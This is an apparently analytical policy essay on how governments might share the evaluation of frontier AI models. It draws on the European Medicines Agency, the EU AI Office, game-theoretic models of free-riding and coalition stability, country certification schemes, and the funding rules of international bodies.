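At the European Medicines Agency, national experts do most of the work and a joint committee makes the judgement. A company that wants to sell a new medicine throughout the EU can submit a single application to the agency. The agency's committee on human medicines, which has a member from every EU country, chooses two members to lead the assessment, called the rapporteur and co-rapporteur. Each has a team drawn mostly from their national regulator. The teams examine the company's evidence, other members comment, and the committee adopts one opinion. The European Commission then decides whether to authorise the medicine, and its decision applies in every EU country. Part of the company's fee goes to the national regulators that did the work.

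The committee can also correct itself. If a company contests an opinion, the committee appoints a new rapporteur and co-rapporteur to examine the case again, so the assessors do not have to defend their own earlier opinion. In July 2024, the committee advised against approving lecanemab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, because of the risk of swelling and bleeding in the brain. After a re-examination, it recommended the drug in November, but only for patients whose genes put them at lower risk.

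An AI version could assign each model to two institutes outside the developer's home country. Each institute would choose its own tasks, test the model separately and submit its report to a committee of all the members. The shared evaluator would need only a small central staff, and a country such as Kenya could vote on the result without employing a dozen specialists.

An international AI evaluator would have to work much faster than the European Medicines Agency. The agency allows up to 210 days for an assessment, excluding the time companies take to answer questions, whereas leading AI companies have released a new model about every two months. Drug assessors also mostly review trials that companies have already run, while AI testers need to run the model themselves. A few strong regulators also tend to do most of the drug assessment work. When the UK left the EU, the agency had to find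 new assessors for more than 370 medicines British experts had been handling. An AI evaluator would probably depend even more heavily on two or three institutes.

### What the EU's AI Office can do

The EU is the closest thing to a shared evaluator with legal powers. Its AI Act gives the European Commission sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it exercises through its AI Office. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

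The Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the documents it can demand don't settle whether the developer has complied, or if it wants to investigate a risk to the whole EU from one of the most capable models. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. Depending on the findings, the Commission can require the developer to comply with the rules, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

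The Office can't insist on testing every model before release. The Act instead requires developers of the most capable models to carry out adversarial testing, which means trying to make the model misbehave. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, point out that the Act does not require an outside tester even for this. The Office also buys some of its expertise from outside organisations. METR, for example, has a contract to help it assess the risk of losing control of a model.

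Member states' own authorities enforce most of the rules on products that use AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. Member states also keep responsibility for national security and defence, which the Act does not cover. If a national authority can't finish an investigation because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office to get that information, but it can't evaluate the model itself under the Act.

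Each member state's government has one representative on the AI Board, which advises the Commission and helps national authorities apply the Act consistently. The Commission has to consult the Board before it evaluates a model, but the Board cannot order or veto an evaluation. A scientific panel of independent experts, selected by the Commission, has a more direct influence on testing. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the Office a formal alert, which may lead to an evaluation. National authorities can call on the same experts, sometimes for a fee.

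Governments elsewhere could copy the Office, the Board and the panel without getting the same result, because the EU has a common legal order. EU law binds companies directly in every member state. A company that objects can take the Commission to the EU's own court, and if it loses, national authorities have to help collect any fine. If Canada, Japan and Kenya set up a similar office by treaty, each parliament would have to pass its own law to give the office any power over companies. Their courts could interpret those laws differently, and any of the governments could decline to enforce a fine.

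The EU's member states have also given up the power to instruct the Commission, which may not take orders from any government and so is not really their agent. They accept this because they can change the law together and because the EU's court can overrule the Commission. Members of a looser body would probably want a board that can give orders, but they would then have difficulty agreeing on what to order.

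### What other governments already have

Schwab and her co-authors looked at what twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer had put in writing by 30 July 2026. They call these "AI middle powers", a group that includes the EU, the UK, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. They found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying general-purpose AI, in sixteen of the twenty. Only six of these are in binding law, and only two bind the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea. (A provision here is a single clause, and most of them sit in guidelines, strategies or bills that no parliament has passed.)

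Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. The others can measure a danger and publish the result, but someone else has to act on it.

The rules in these documents seem a weak basis for mutual recognition. In most cases, the documents name a type of test without specifying what counts as passing, and 90 of the 136 provisions involve developers or users of AI assessing themselves. Governments that recognised one another's results under these rules would mostly be accepting companies' own assurances, with no common standard for judging them.

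Most governments have given their national institutes no power over developers, so a shared evaluator without such power would take none away. This weakens the common objection that sharing requires governments to surrender power to an international body. Governments would still give up some control over which models get tested and who hears the results first.

The study is a draft that records what governments have written and does not measure how well anyone tests. Its counts also depend on how governments write. Australia accounts for 25 of the 136 provisions, including 13 from the state of New South Wales.

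### The case for national control

Secrecy is the strongest reason to leave an evaluation to a national body. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing systems, most of them American, in fields such as aviation, medical software and nuclear plant computer security. Public bodies did more of the auditing where the information was sensitive, the possible harm was severe and poorly understood, and companies' claims were expensive to verify. Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take a direct part in the AI tests that carry the most risk, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings, and that private firms could do more routine work under supervision.

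They did not ask whether the public body should be national or shared, and all of their cases involve a single jurisdiction. But a national institute seems better suited to work involving sensitive information, because its staff can hold security clearances and compare a model's answers with classified files that their government would not share with a dozen others.

Governments could easily overstate how much testing requires security clearance. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues note in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that a large share of the work on biological tests does not. For example, a tester can assess how well a model helps with ordinary laboratory problems, such as an experiment that keeps failing, without using secret information.

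Speed also favours national control. A minister can order a test at once, while a board of twelve governments may need a week to agree on one. Thurnherr and her co-authors suggest that when a danger is near and no good test for it exists, whoever can competently develop one fastest should do so. That would often be a national institute or a company working for one. However, a shared evaluator with standing orders to test every new model could be just as quick.

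Voters can also hold a national institute to account, at least indirectly. If it misses a danger, members of parliament can question the minister, and voters can remove the government. Nobody can vote out the director of an international body, and each member government can blame the others for its mistakes. In practice, though, voters often have little control over a national institute, because one without a legal mandate can publish as little as its minister likes, and the quality of AI testing decides few elections.

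The last argument is that having several institutes protects against an error by any one of them, but only if they don't all rely on the same faulty tests.

### The case for sharing

A full national institute needs more specialists than most countries could hire. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body would need hundreds of people to audit AI in a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU, with up to a dozen to investigate a single threat. They scaled the staff of other American regulators to the size of the US generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024. The result depends heavily on which field of regulation they scale from. Medical devices give 100 to 200 people, aviation 600 to 900, and nuclear computer security 1,250 to 2,000. They call the estimate a rough first attempt, and the industry has grown a great deal since 2024.

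Separate national institutes would be hard to staff even at the low end of the size range. If twelve governments each wanted an institute the size of Britain's, with about 100 employees, they would need 1,200 people, many of whom could earn far more at the companies they were testing. A shared evaluator with 300 people would be three times the size of each national institute but would need only a quarter of the total staff, drawn from the same small pool.

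Sharing also spares developers from repeating the same work. Each institute that tests a model needs an account, a contract and engineers who can answer its questions, usually in the few weeks before release. A company might manage this for two institutes but not for twelve. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an opinion post on a website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), argues that standard tests would lower companies' costs across borders and help new firms enter the market. Developers only benefit if governments accept the shared result in place of their own tests. If twelve national institutes still ran their own, developers would have to deal with thirteen evaluators, including the shared one.

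Governments with no institute gain the most from a shared evaluator. The same post counts 11 jurisdictions with an AI safety institute or something similar, so most governments have no such body to ask. Schwab and colleagues found no provisions on evaluating general-purpose AI in Peru, South Africa, Switzerland or Taiwan. Switzerland could presumably afford to build an institute, but Peru's realistic choice is between a shared evaluator and whatever a larger country or a company decides to publish.

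### Dividing the work by type of test

Governments don't have to choose one arrangement for every test. The reasons that Stein and colleagues give for public auditing pull in different directions once the choice is between national and shared bodies. Sensitive information favours a national institute, but high costs favour a shared one. Severe and uncertain dangers favour having both, because a second opinion is worth most when a mistake would be very expensive. A sensible division might look like this:

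| Type of test | Who develops it | Who runs it | Who judges the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public question sets and tests in different languages | The shared evaluator, with speakers of each language | Any recognised institute, or a licensed private firm | The institute that ran it, and the others accept the result |
| Cyber and biology tests with the safeguards off | The shared evaluator and one national institute, separately | The same two bodies | Each of them, in separate reports |
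| Tests that use classified information | A national institute | The same institute, with cleared staff | Its government, which tells the others as much as it can |

Mutual recognition is safest for public question sets, because any member can easily rerun a result that looks wrong. Pairs of institutes have begun to work together on harder tests. For example, South Korea and Singapore have jointly tested whether AI agents leak data.

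For the cyber and biology tests, the two bodies could share the computers and the secure laboratory, much as ABACC and the IAEA share cameras. They should write their tasks separately, because shared tasks are the most likely reason both would make the same mistake. The national institute should come from outside the developer's home country, because otherwise a government that wanted to protect its own company could influence one of the two reports.

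Classified tests are the hardest to fit into this division of work. A government that uses secret information to find a serious danger may be unable to explain how it knows, and the other members would have to decide how far to trust it. The government could at least name the model and the kind of danger. The shared evaluator could then look for the same danger using methods it can show to everyone.

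## When governments contribute and when they free-ride

However the work is divided, governments have to do their part. They may be tempted to free-ride on testing that others pay for, or to accept the system while shielding their own developers from it. In the second case, a government might pay on time and vote for strict testing, then give a favoured company an extra month before the testers arrive, or find a security reason to withhold the company's best model.

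Any government might free-ride to save money, but only those with frontier developers have a company to shield from evaluation. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), governments will want assurance that others are neither free-riding nor undercutting them. They would have to check for each separately, because a missed payment shows up in the accounts while a shielded model may go unnoticed for years. Ho and colleagues describe self-reporting as the least intrusive way to monitor states that have reason to undercut one another. Self-reporting could establish who has paid, but a government protecting a company is unlikely to report that it is doing so.

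### One good test or one careless country

If one competent team tests a new model and publishes the results, every government can use them, and a second identical test adds little. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer called this kind of benefit a "best shot". The main risk is that each government waits for another to act, which may also happen with audits.

Protecting a model's weights from theft is what Hirshleifer called a "weakest link" problem. If nine countries guard their copies well but the tenth doesn't, thieves can steal the tenth's copy, and the other nine have wasted their effort.

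Suppose each of ten governments can spend 3.5 on security, and each gains 10 only if all ten do. If the other nine pay, a government that skips its share saves 3.5 but loses 10, so it has no reason to free-ride. But if it expects any other government not to pay, it has no reason to pay either. It will pay only if it sees at least a 35% chance that all nine others will, which requires about an 89% chance for each if their choices are independent and equally likely.

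A shared evaluator could raise that confidence by checking every member's security. It could do less about a country whose companies profit from carelessness, because a profit worth more than 6.5 to that country would outweigh its gain from joint safety.

Most of the evaluator's work falls between these two cases. Each contribution adds to the total benefit by paying for tests of more models, in more languages and for more dangers.

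### Ten equal governments

Suppose ten equal governments can each join an evaluator or stay out. Joining costs 3.5, and each member's contribution pays for tests worth 1 to every government, including outsiders. With k members, each member gets k − 3.5 and each outsider gets k. If all ten join, each gets 6.5, or 65 in total.

A government acting alone never gains by joining, because it pays 3.5 for tests that are worth 1 to itself, even though they are worth 10 to the whole group. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each government does better by not contributing, whatever the others do, but all do better if everyone contributes than if no one does.

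Suppose the members can act together and, if one leaves, the others continue as long as they still benefit. Three members would each get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, so they would stop. Four members would each get 0.5. If one of the four left, the other three would stop and the leaver would get nothing, so all four stay.

In a group of five, each member gets 1.5. If one leaves, it gets 4, and the other four carry on because they still get 0.5 each. A group of five therefore loses a member, and for the same reason no fifth government will join a group of four. Every larger group also loses a member. Even in the full group of ten, each member gets 6.5 but could get 9 by leaving.

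The only stable coalition therefore has four members. The ten governments get 26 in total, 40% of what they could have had, and the six outsiders get 24 of that 26. The example doesn't determine which four governments will join, and each would rather be one of the six outsiders.

Economists have studied this problem mostly in environmental treaties. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) models agreements that no outside authority can enforce, so governments join and comply only if it is in their own interest. One model determines the number of members, the terms and the outsiders' behaviour together. In the other, governments interact repeatedly and can renegotiate the agreement. In both, agreements do little better than no cooperation when many countries share the resource.

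Barrett later added that cooperation is often hardest when it would bring the largest gains (Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, 1999). The ten-government example shows the same pattern. If joining costs 1.5, the stable coalition shrinks to two governments and produces a gain of 17 out of a possible 85. If joining costs 8.5, nine governments join and produce a gain of 13.5 out of a possible 15. A cheap and valuable evaluator can keep running with very few members, so each member has less reason to think its own exit would end the benefits.

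Later work casts doubt on how general these results are. *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) points out that the consensus that coalitions would be small rested on examples with particular formulas. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) found that a coalition can be large and grow over time if its members cooperate only partially.

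*Formation of International Environmental Agreements* (Heal, 1994) showed that fixed costs, or contributions that reinforce one another, can protect a coalition from free-riding under certain conditions. An AI evaluation body might have both, because it needs a secure laboratory however many members it has, and each country's incident reports could improve everyone's tests. Nobody has measured how strong these effects would be.

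### Giving outsiders less

The evaluator could reserve some of its benefits for members. Suppose outsiders receive only a share s of the value of the tests. A government that leaves the full group of ten then gets 9s instead of 6.5, so it stays if s is at most 6.5/9, or about 72%. Smaller groups need to reserve more:

| Members | What each member gets | What a member gets by leaving if outsiders receive everything | Largest outsider share at which nobody gains by leaving |
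|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 9 | About 72% |
| 9 | 5.5 | 8 | About 69% |
| 8 | 4.5 | 7 | About 64% |
| 7 | 3.5 | 6 | About 58% |
| 6 | 2.5 | 5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4 | 37.5% |

A large membership is easier to keep than to build. With the outsiders' share at 70%, all ten governments would stay. But if one left for another reason, such as a change of ruling party, each of the remaining nine would do slightly better by leaving, and the group could shrink to four. A group that began with four members would have to keep the outsiders' share below 37.5% to attract a fifth.

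The evaluator could offer full reports, staff training, help with repairs and the right to request tests only to members. It can't limit every benefit to them, because when a developer fixes a flaw, the repair protects every user. Withholding urgent warnings from outsiders would be unwise, since an attack on a bank in a non-member country could spread to banks in member countries. A sensible rule would give warnings to everyone and keep most services for members, though it's hard to say whether that would bring the outsiders' share below 72%.

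### Making cheats pay later

Governments that meet every year can respond to what others did the year before. Suppose all cooperation ends once any government stops contributing. Let d be the weight a government gives to next year's benefits compared with this year's. If it keeps contributing, it gets 6.5 every year, which is worth 6.5/(1 − d) today. If it stops, it gets 9 this year and nothing afterwards. Contributing is at least as good as stopping if 6.5/(1 − d) is at least 9, which means d must be at least 2.5/9, or about 0.28. Even a fairly short-sighted government could meet that condition.

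If the others take four years to notice, a government that cheats collects 9 in each of those years. It then does better by staying honest only if d⁴ is at least 2.5/9, which means that d, the weight it gives next year's benefits, must be at least about 0.73. Everyone would notice an open exit at once, so this case fits a government that stays a member in name while quietly shielding a developer. If that government also saw a 30% chance of the evaluator collapsing within a year, its d would be 0.7 at most, and it would do better by cheating. Catching cheats sooner has much the same effect as making governments more patient.

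But the other members may not carry out the threat to end all cooperation. After one government leaves, the other nine get 5.5 each if they continue and nothing if they stop, so the government that leaves can expect them to keep cooperating.

The folk theorem, a result in game theory, implies that patient players who keep meeting can sustain full cooperation. Barrett objects that the theorem assumes players can't renegotiate, but governments often do. They renegotiated the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, several times in its first decade. Barrett argues that three or more countries may be unable to sustain full cooperation once they can renegotiate.

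A milder punishment is easier to believe. Suppose a government that skipped its contribution has to pay the next year while three others take a year off, so seven governments contribute. The three that don't pay get 7 each instead of 6.5, so they have reason to insist on the punishment. The offender gained 2.5 by skipping but now gets 3.5, which is 3 less than usual. This deters it if d is at least 0.83. The other six payers also get only 3.5 and would rather forgive the offender, so the rules should not let a majority cancel the punishment.

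### Participation clauses and side payments

A minimum participation clause prevents a treaty from taking effect until enough governments have joined. If the evaluator's treaty required all ten governments, one that stayed out would get nothing instead of 6.5, so all ten should join. But if nine joined and the tenth refused, the nine would be better off dropping the clause and going ahead, which makes the requirement hard to believe. A minimum of seven is more credible, but the three outsiders would each get 7 while each member got 3.5.

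The clause can also give one country a lot of bargaining power. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases could take effect only after 55 countries joined, including industrial countries responsible for at least 55% of all industrial countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the US pulled out, the treaty could not reach the emissions threshold without Russia. Russia ratified it in late 2004, several months after the EU agreed to support Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization.

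For an AI evaluator, a better entry-into-force clause would require the home governments of, say, three of the five leading developers to join, because the evaluator's access to models depends on those governments. Since several of those developers are in the US, this could give the US government the kind of leverage Russia had when the Kyoto Protocol could not take effect without Russian ratification.

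Members could also pay others to join. In the example, a fifth government gets 4 if it stays outside the group of four and 1.5 if it joins, so the four would have to pay it 2.5. Its contribution is worth 1 to each of them, so each gains about 0.4 after paying its share. But each of the four now has a reason to leave. If one does, the other three and the newcomer would still gain by continuing as a group of four, and the one that left would get 4 instead of about 0.9.

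Barrett concludes that payments between governments do almost nothing by themselves to increase the cooperation that governments can sustain. In the Montreal Protocol, they shifted the problem from cutting rich countries' emissions to getting rich countries to pay poorer ones. But they made it fairer to threaten poorer countries with trade sanctions, because those countries would not have to pay to comply.

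### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most developed proposal for using trade to keep countries in an AI agreement. It calls for an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards for non-military AI and certify countries rather than companies or models. To earn a certificate, a country would have to write the standards into its law and show that it could enforce them.

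The national regulator would deal with the companies. In one version of the standards, it would license frontier models, the companies that train them, and large data centres. The suggested thresholds were 10²⁴ computing operations for a model and 1,000 advanced chips for a data centre. A company would describe a planned model to the regulator before building it, and the company or an outside tester would assess the model's risks. Trager and colleagues expected the threshold for models to change as training methods improved.

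The organisation would therefore review governments' own checks instead of testing most models itself. For countries that can't afford a capable regulator, it would offer to monitor their companies, while the home government kept the power to punish them. This optional service is the nearest thing to a shared evaluator, and it would give smaller countries a cheap way to qualify.

Certified countries could refuse to import goods if anyone in the supply chain had used AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to export advanced chips to uncertified countries. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack 2024) distinguishes basic enforcement, in which each country chooses whether to impose these restrictions, from strong enforcement, in which a country must put them into its own law before it can be certified.

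The strong form addresses governments' reluctance to punish, which weakens the threats in the ten-government example. Normally, some government has to act first against a country that breaks the rules, and each would rather leave that burden to others. Restrictions that are already law apply automatically, and governments would have to act together to avoid them. But this form is harder to launch. Trager and colleagues also warn that the exit of a few important markets could set off a cascade of exits, after which the agreement might fall back to its basic form or collapse.

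Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest starting with a few major players, whose trade policies would then draw others in. In the ten-government example, losing trade has the same effect on outsiders as receiving a smaller share of the benefits. If they are left with the equivalent of 60% of the benefits, a group of eight will grow to ten, but a group of six will shrink to four. The founders therefore need to offer a large enough market from the start.

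Companies might help persuade their governments to join. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that certified AI systems gain easier access to foreign markets and avoid some of the cost of meeting each country's rules separately. A developer that wanted those advantages could lobby its government, though the paper's argument is about certifying systems, not countries.

### Lessons from planes, ships and banks

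Trager and colleagues modelled their organisation on three existing bodies, including the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO). ICAO audits how well governments oversee aviation and publishes the results. It can't ground airlines, but the US can bar a country's airlines if that country's oversight falls short of international standards. The IMO audits countries in a similar way, and ports can detain or turn away ships from countries that fail.

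The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) assesses countries' controls on money laundering and lists those with serious weaknesses. The lists have effect because other governments act on them. In July 2026, for example, the Government of Bermuda (2026) told financial institutions to consider the FATF's assessments and take appropriate action. The FATF reviews countries' progress fairly often. Its *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), published in June, names Algeria, Bolivia and Bulgaria among those it had reviewed since February.

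Consequences can take much longer. Iran promised reforms in June 2016, and its action plan expired in January 2018, according to the Centrale Bank van Aruba. The FATF waited until October 2019 to call for closer supervision of Iranian banks' foreign branches.

Trager and colleagues offer evidence that such bodies work, noting that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. Compliance with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Neither comparison isolates the effect of certification. Aircraft also became much safer for technical reasons, and countries can adopt every FATF recommendation without reducing money laundering, which the paper accepts is hard to measure. The paper also cites a 2022 study which found that treaties enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their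 aims.

AI would be harder to stop at a border than an aeroplane. A car may contain parts that an engineer designed with help from an uncertified model, and no one could tell by inspecting the car. Barrett saw a similar problem for climate policy, because officials can't realistically work out the emissions behind every traded product. The Montreal Protocol also threatened to restrict goods made with ozone-depleting chemicals, but its members never needed to. Governments would probably have more success restricting the direct sale of uncertified models and the export of chips.

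Members must also be willing to carry out the threat. Barrett argues that the Montreal sanctions were credible mainly because members feared that production would move to countries outside the treaty. Restricting trade protected the members' own industries as well as the ozone layer. AI companies that have to wait for testing would similarly want their governments to keep out untested foreign rivals. But if the uncertified country were the US, the other members might have to give up some of the best models available, and many of their own companies would object.

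A country that lost trade could complain to the WTO. Its judges would ask how important the protected interest is, how much the restriction helps, how far it limits trade, and whether a milder measure would do. Trager and colleagues think AI controls would probably pass this test if they reduced the risks and followed agreed international standards. Barrett thought the Montreal sanctions plainly broke the rule against discrimination, although no country had complained by 1999.

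The proposal does less to stop governments from shielding their own companies. Trager and colleagues leave inspections to national regulators to keep company secrets within the country, and would let countries recommend standards without giving their technical reasons. This would make a government with frontier developers more willing to join, but it would also leave that government to judge its own companies. Trager and colleagues allow for a stricter option, in which the organisation or a leading state inspects foreign companies directly and other countries make trade conditional on these inspections, but they expect it to be controversial.

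A certificate could show that a country has a working regulator, but not that its models are safe, because evaluations can't yet give that assurance (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025).

### When one member is much larger

Governments differ greatly in size, though it is convenient to assume they are equal. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) modelled alliances whose members act in their own interest and share a benefit such as protection from attack. They concluded that members will provide too little of the shared benefit and that larger members will pay more than their proportional share.

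Suppose each contribution in the ten-government example is still worth 10 in total, but one large government gets 4 of it and the other nine get about 0.67 each. The large government contributes even if nobody else does, because 4 is more than the cost of 3.5, and the others don't contribute. The large government pays the whole cost for 40% of the benefit, and the group gains 6.5 instead of the 65 it would gain if all ten contributed.

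Figures for NATO in 1964, collected in the University of Georgia's *International Alliances*, fit the theory loosely. The US spent 9% of its gross national product on defence, Germany 5.5%, Belgium 3.7% and Denmark 3.3%. But Turkey, whose economy was smaller than Denmark's, spent 5.8%. Military budgets also pay for things allies don't share, such as disputes with a neighbour or wars elsewhere, so they are an imperfect measure of each country's contribution to the alliance.

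The theory may not fully apply to AI evaluation, because a large country can keep the benefit to itself. American forces that deter an attack on Europe protect Belgium whether or not Belgium pays, but an American test of a new model helps Belgium only if the US government shares the results or the developer fixes any flaws found. A large government may therefore spend heavily on evaluation and still contribute little to the group.

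### Perfect compliance with a weak agreement

Governments can also keep everyone in the agreement by requiring smaller contributions. Suppose each member receives services from the evaluator, such as training, worth 1. If all ten governments contribute fully, a government gains 2.5 by leaving, which is more than the services are worth. If all ten cut their contributions to 40%, a government gains only 1 by leaving, and losing the services cancels that out. All ten can then stay and keep their promises, but the tests are worth only 26 to them in total, the same as when four governments contribute fully.

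Perfect compliance with an agreement would show little about how much the agreement had achieved. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued this in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* They accepted that governments mostly comply with treaties and have done so with little enforcement. But they argued that governments often write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. Complying with such treaties does not mean that governments would comply with demanding ones.

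The opposing view is that governments mostly break treaties for reasons other than deliberate cheating, so help works better than punishment. Downs, in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, describes this as the managerial school, whose members consider formal enforcement almost irrelevant. In an AI evaluation body, this view fits a country that lacks trained testers better than one protecting a profitable company.

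Barrett thinks both sides pay too little attention to countries that leave or never join. A country has to comply only with treaties it belongs to. Canada, for example, was on course to miss its Kyoto Protocol target by a wide margin when it announced in 2011 that it would withdraw. Barrett argues that if members can credibly threaten a punishment severe enough to stop a country from leaving, they can also deter smaller violations, because these need only smaller punishments.

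The Paris Declaration's loosely worded promise on access raises the same doubt. To judge whether a stronger agreement had any effect, governments should look for sacrifices that members would not otherwise have made. For example, a home government might have given testers a model it would previously have withheld, or delayed a release that its own company wanted. If no member had made such a sacrifice after several years, the agreement would probably be too weak.

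### When rivals are both members

Each government in the example cares only about its own gains. Rivals such as the US and China may also dislike each other's gains. Suppose two of the ten are rivals, and each subtracts half of the other's gain from its own. If both contribute, each values the result at 6.5 − 3.25 = 3.25. If one cheats, it gets 9 and its rival gets 5.5, so the cheater values the result at 9 − 2.75 = 6.25.

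If cheating ends all cooperation, a rival will stay honest only if it values next year's benefits at least 0.48 times as much as this year's, compared with 0.28 before. If the others take four years to notice the cheating, the minimum is 0.83, compared with 0.73 before. Rivals therefore need faster detection than friends, but they are also less likely to allow the inspections that would provide it.

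There are still good reasons to include both countries as members. If only one belonged, its companies could argue that every testing delay helped the other country get ahead. Testing both countries' models under the same rules would weaken that argument. Where safety depends on the least careful country, leaving out either one could prevent the body from achieving its purpose.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that the US, China and any other country that can make advanced chips first negotiate an agreement and create an agency to oversee AI training. Members would get technical support, while export controls would keep advanced hardware from outsiders. A small founding group has some theoretical appeal, because Barrett's pessimistic result about renegotiation applies only to groups of three or more. But a bargain between two rivals would also depend on each believing what it learns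 about the other.

Trager and colleagues doubt that the great powers agree on AI as much as they do on aviation or on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. A rival could use inspections to learn what the leading companies can do. But the powers share an interest in preventing global catastrophes and in keeping smaller actors from threatening them with AI, including freely available models. The US and Chinese governments would presumably both want to know if a model that anyone can download could help a terrorist make a pathogen.

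The two countries could therefore begin with open-weight models. Testers in each country can download and run the same files, so neither government has to admit foreign inspectors or hand over an unreleased model. They could agree on the tests, compare results, and warn each other about dangerous models. Cheating would be fairly easy to catch, because anyone with enough computers could repeat the test.

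Testing closed models would require more trust between governments. Trager and colleagues suggest that a global agreement with modest standards could coexist with a smaller club with stricter ones. Allies in the club could give one another's testers deep access, while both rivals belonged to the wider body. The wider body would achieve less, but a government could join it without admitting its rival's inspectors to its companies' laboratories.

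## Funding rules, withheld payments and withdrawals

A government that joins an evaluator can still pay late, attach conditions to its money, or leave. The funding rules affect how much harm this does, whom the evaluator can hire, and which tests it runs. Several international bodies have recently lost funding from a large contributor, so there is better evidence on this than on most questions about a shared evaluator, although none of those bodies tests AI.

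### What serious testing costs

The budget of the UK's AI Security Institute is the best guide to what such a body would cost. Its parent department, DSIT (2025), planned to spend £66 million on it in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years to maintain its current operations. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which does not give the period this covers. The equivalent US agency gets only $10 million a year, according to an opinion piece in Mint, *The UK has already built the watchdog*.

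The British budget covers research as well as testing, so testing alone would cost less. But a shared evaluator would have costs the British institute avoids, such as working in several languages and vetting staff from many countries. If twelve governments split £66 million equally, each would pay £5.5 million a year, which most could easily afford. It is harder to ensure that they pay every year without letting them choose the results.

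### Five kinds of income

An evaluator could charge its members assessed contributions, which they owe under an agreed scale. It could also accept voluntary contributions, with or without conditions, receive support from its host country, or charge developers for testing.

| Source of money | Staffing | Choice of tests | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed contributions | Supports permanent posts if members pay on time | Follows the common programme | A large payer can still threaten to withhold its dues |
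| Voluntary gifts without conditions | Favours short contracts, because the gifts may stop | Left to the evaluator | Staff have reason to please likely donors |
| Earmarked gifts, which the donor restricts to a purpose | Ties posts to the donor's project | Follows the donor's priorities | The donor can get its way without persuading the board |
| Host-country funding | Provides cheap premises, but the host's visa rules affect who can work there | May favour tests that use the host's equipment | The host can threaten to withdraw the building |
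| Fees from developers | Rises and falls with the number of new models | Favours models whose developers pay | The evaluator may fear losing a client |

An earmark sometimes changes spending less than the donor expects. Suppose the evaluator planned to spend 25 units of its common budget on cyber tests, and a member gives it 20 more for cyber tests only. The staff can spend the gift on those tests and move 20 units of the common budget to other work, so cyber spending stays at 25. A gift of 40 units would raise cyber spending to at least 40.

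Earmarked gifts can also drain the common budget. If a test costs 2 to run and adds 0.5 to the cost of security and computers, a donor that pays only the 2 leaves the other members to pay the other 0.5. Ten such gifts would take 5 from the common budget. The evaluator should therefore charge donors the full cost.

### Earmarks as a substitute for votes

Graham (2015) argues in *Money and multilateralism* that funding rules partly determine how governments run an international body. Her main case is the UN, which once relied mainly on mandatory contributions and now relies disproportionately on restricted voluntary ones. Because a restricted gift is a deal between one donor and the organisation, she describes the UN as increasingly bilateral, even though its members still meet and vote together.

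In *The institutional design of funding rules at international organizations*, Graham follows the UN's economic development bodies over time and argues that the governments that loosened the rules wanted the UN to do more, not to weaken it. Flexible rules attracted more money. The UN Development Programme lifted its ban on earmarks in 1967, but the largest effects came decades later. The founders of an AI evaluator could make the same mistake if they accepted earmarks to get through a first year with little funding.

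Earmarks are most useful to donors when they can't outvote other members. Graham's *Power, Control, and the Logic of Substitution in Institutional Design* compares institutions that finance climate projects. Those linked to development banks give larger contributors more votes. In the UN system, where members expect equal votes, wealthy governments instead pursued rules that let them earmark their money.

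This suggests that an evaluator with equal votes and a complete ban on earmarks might struggle to attract rich members, who could gain control through neither extra votes nor earmarks. A compromise would be to limit earmarks to a fifth of the budget and publish the conditions of each gift. But the evidence comes mostly from bodies that hand out money, so it applies better to choosing which models to test than to scoring them.

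### If the largest payer leaves

Suppose five members share a budget of 100. They could divide it equally, in proportion to income, or in proportion to income with a cap of 30 on any member's dues. The cap shifts the part of the richest member's bill above 30 to the others, in proportion to their income.

| Member | Share of the group's income | Dues by income | Equal dues | Dues by income, capped at 30 |
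|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 20% | 20 | 20 | 28 |
| C | 15% | 15 | 20 | 21 |
| D | 10% | 10 | 20 | 14 |
| E | 5% | 5 | 20 | 7 |
| **Budget left if A leaves** | | 50 | 80 | 70 |
| **Increase the others need to fill the gap** | | 100% | 25% | 43% |

Equal dues leave the smallest gap when A leaves, but E has a tenth of A's income and would pay the same amount, so it may well refuse to join. The cap is more practical. To restore the full budget after A leaves, B, C, D and E have to pay 40, 30, 20 and 10 under either income scale. With the cap, they already pay part of that increase while A is a member, so their dues rise less when it leaves.

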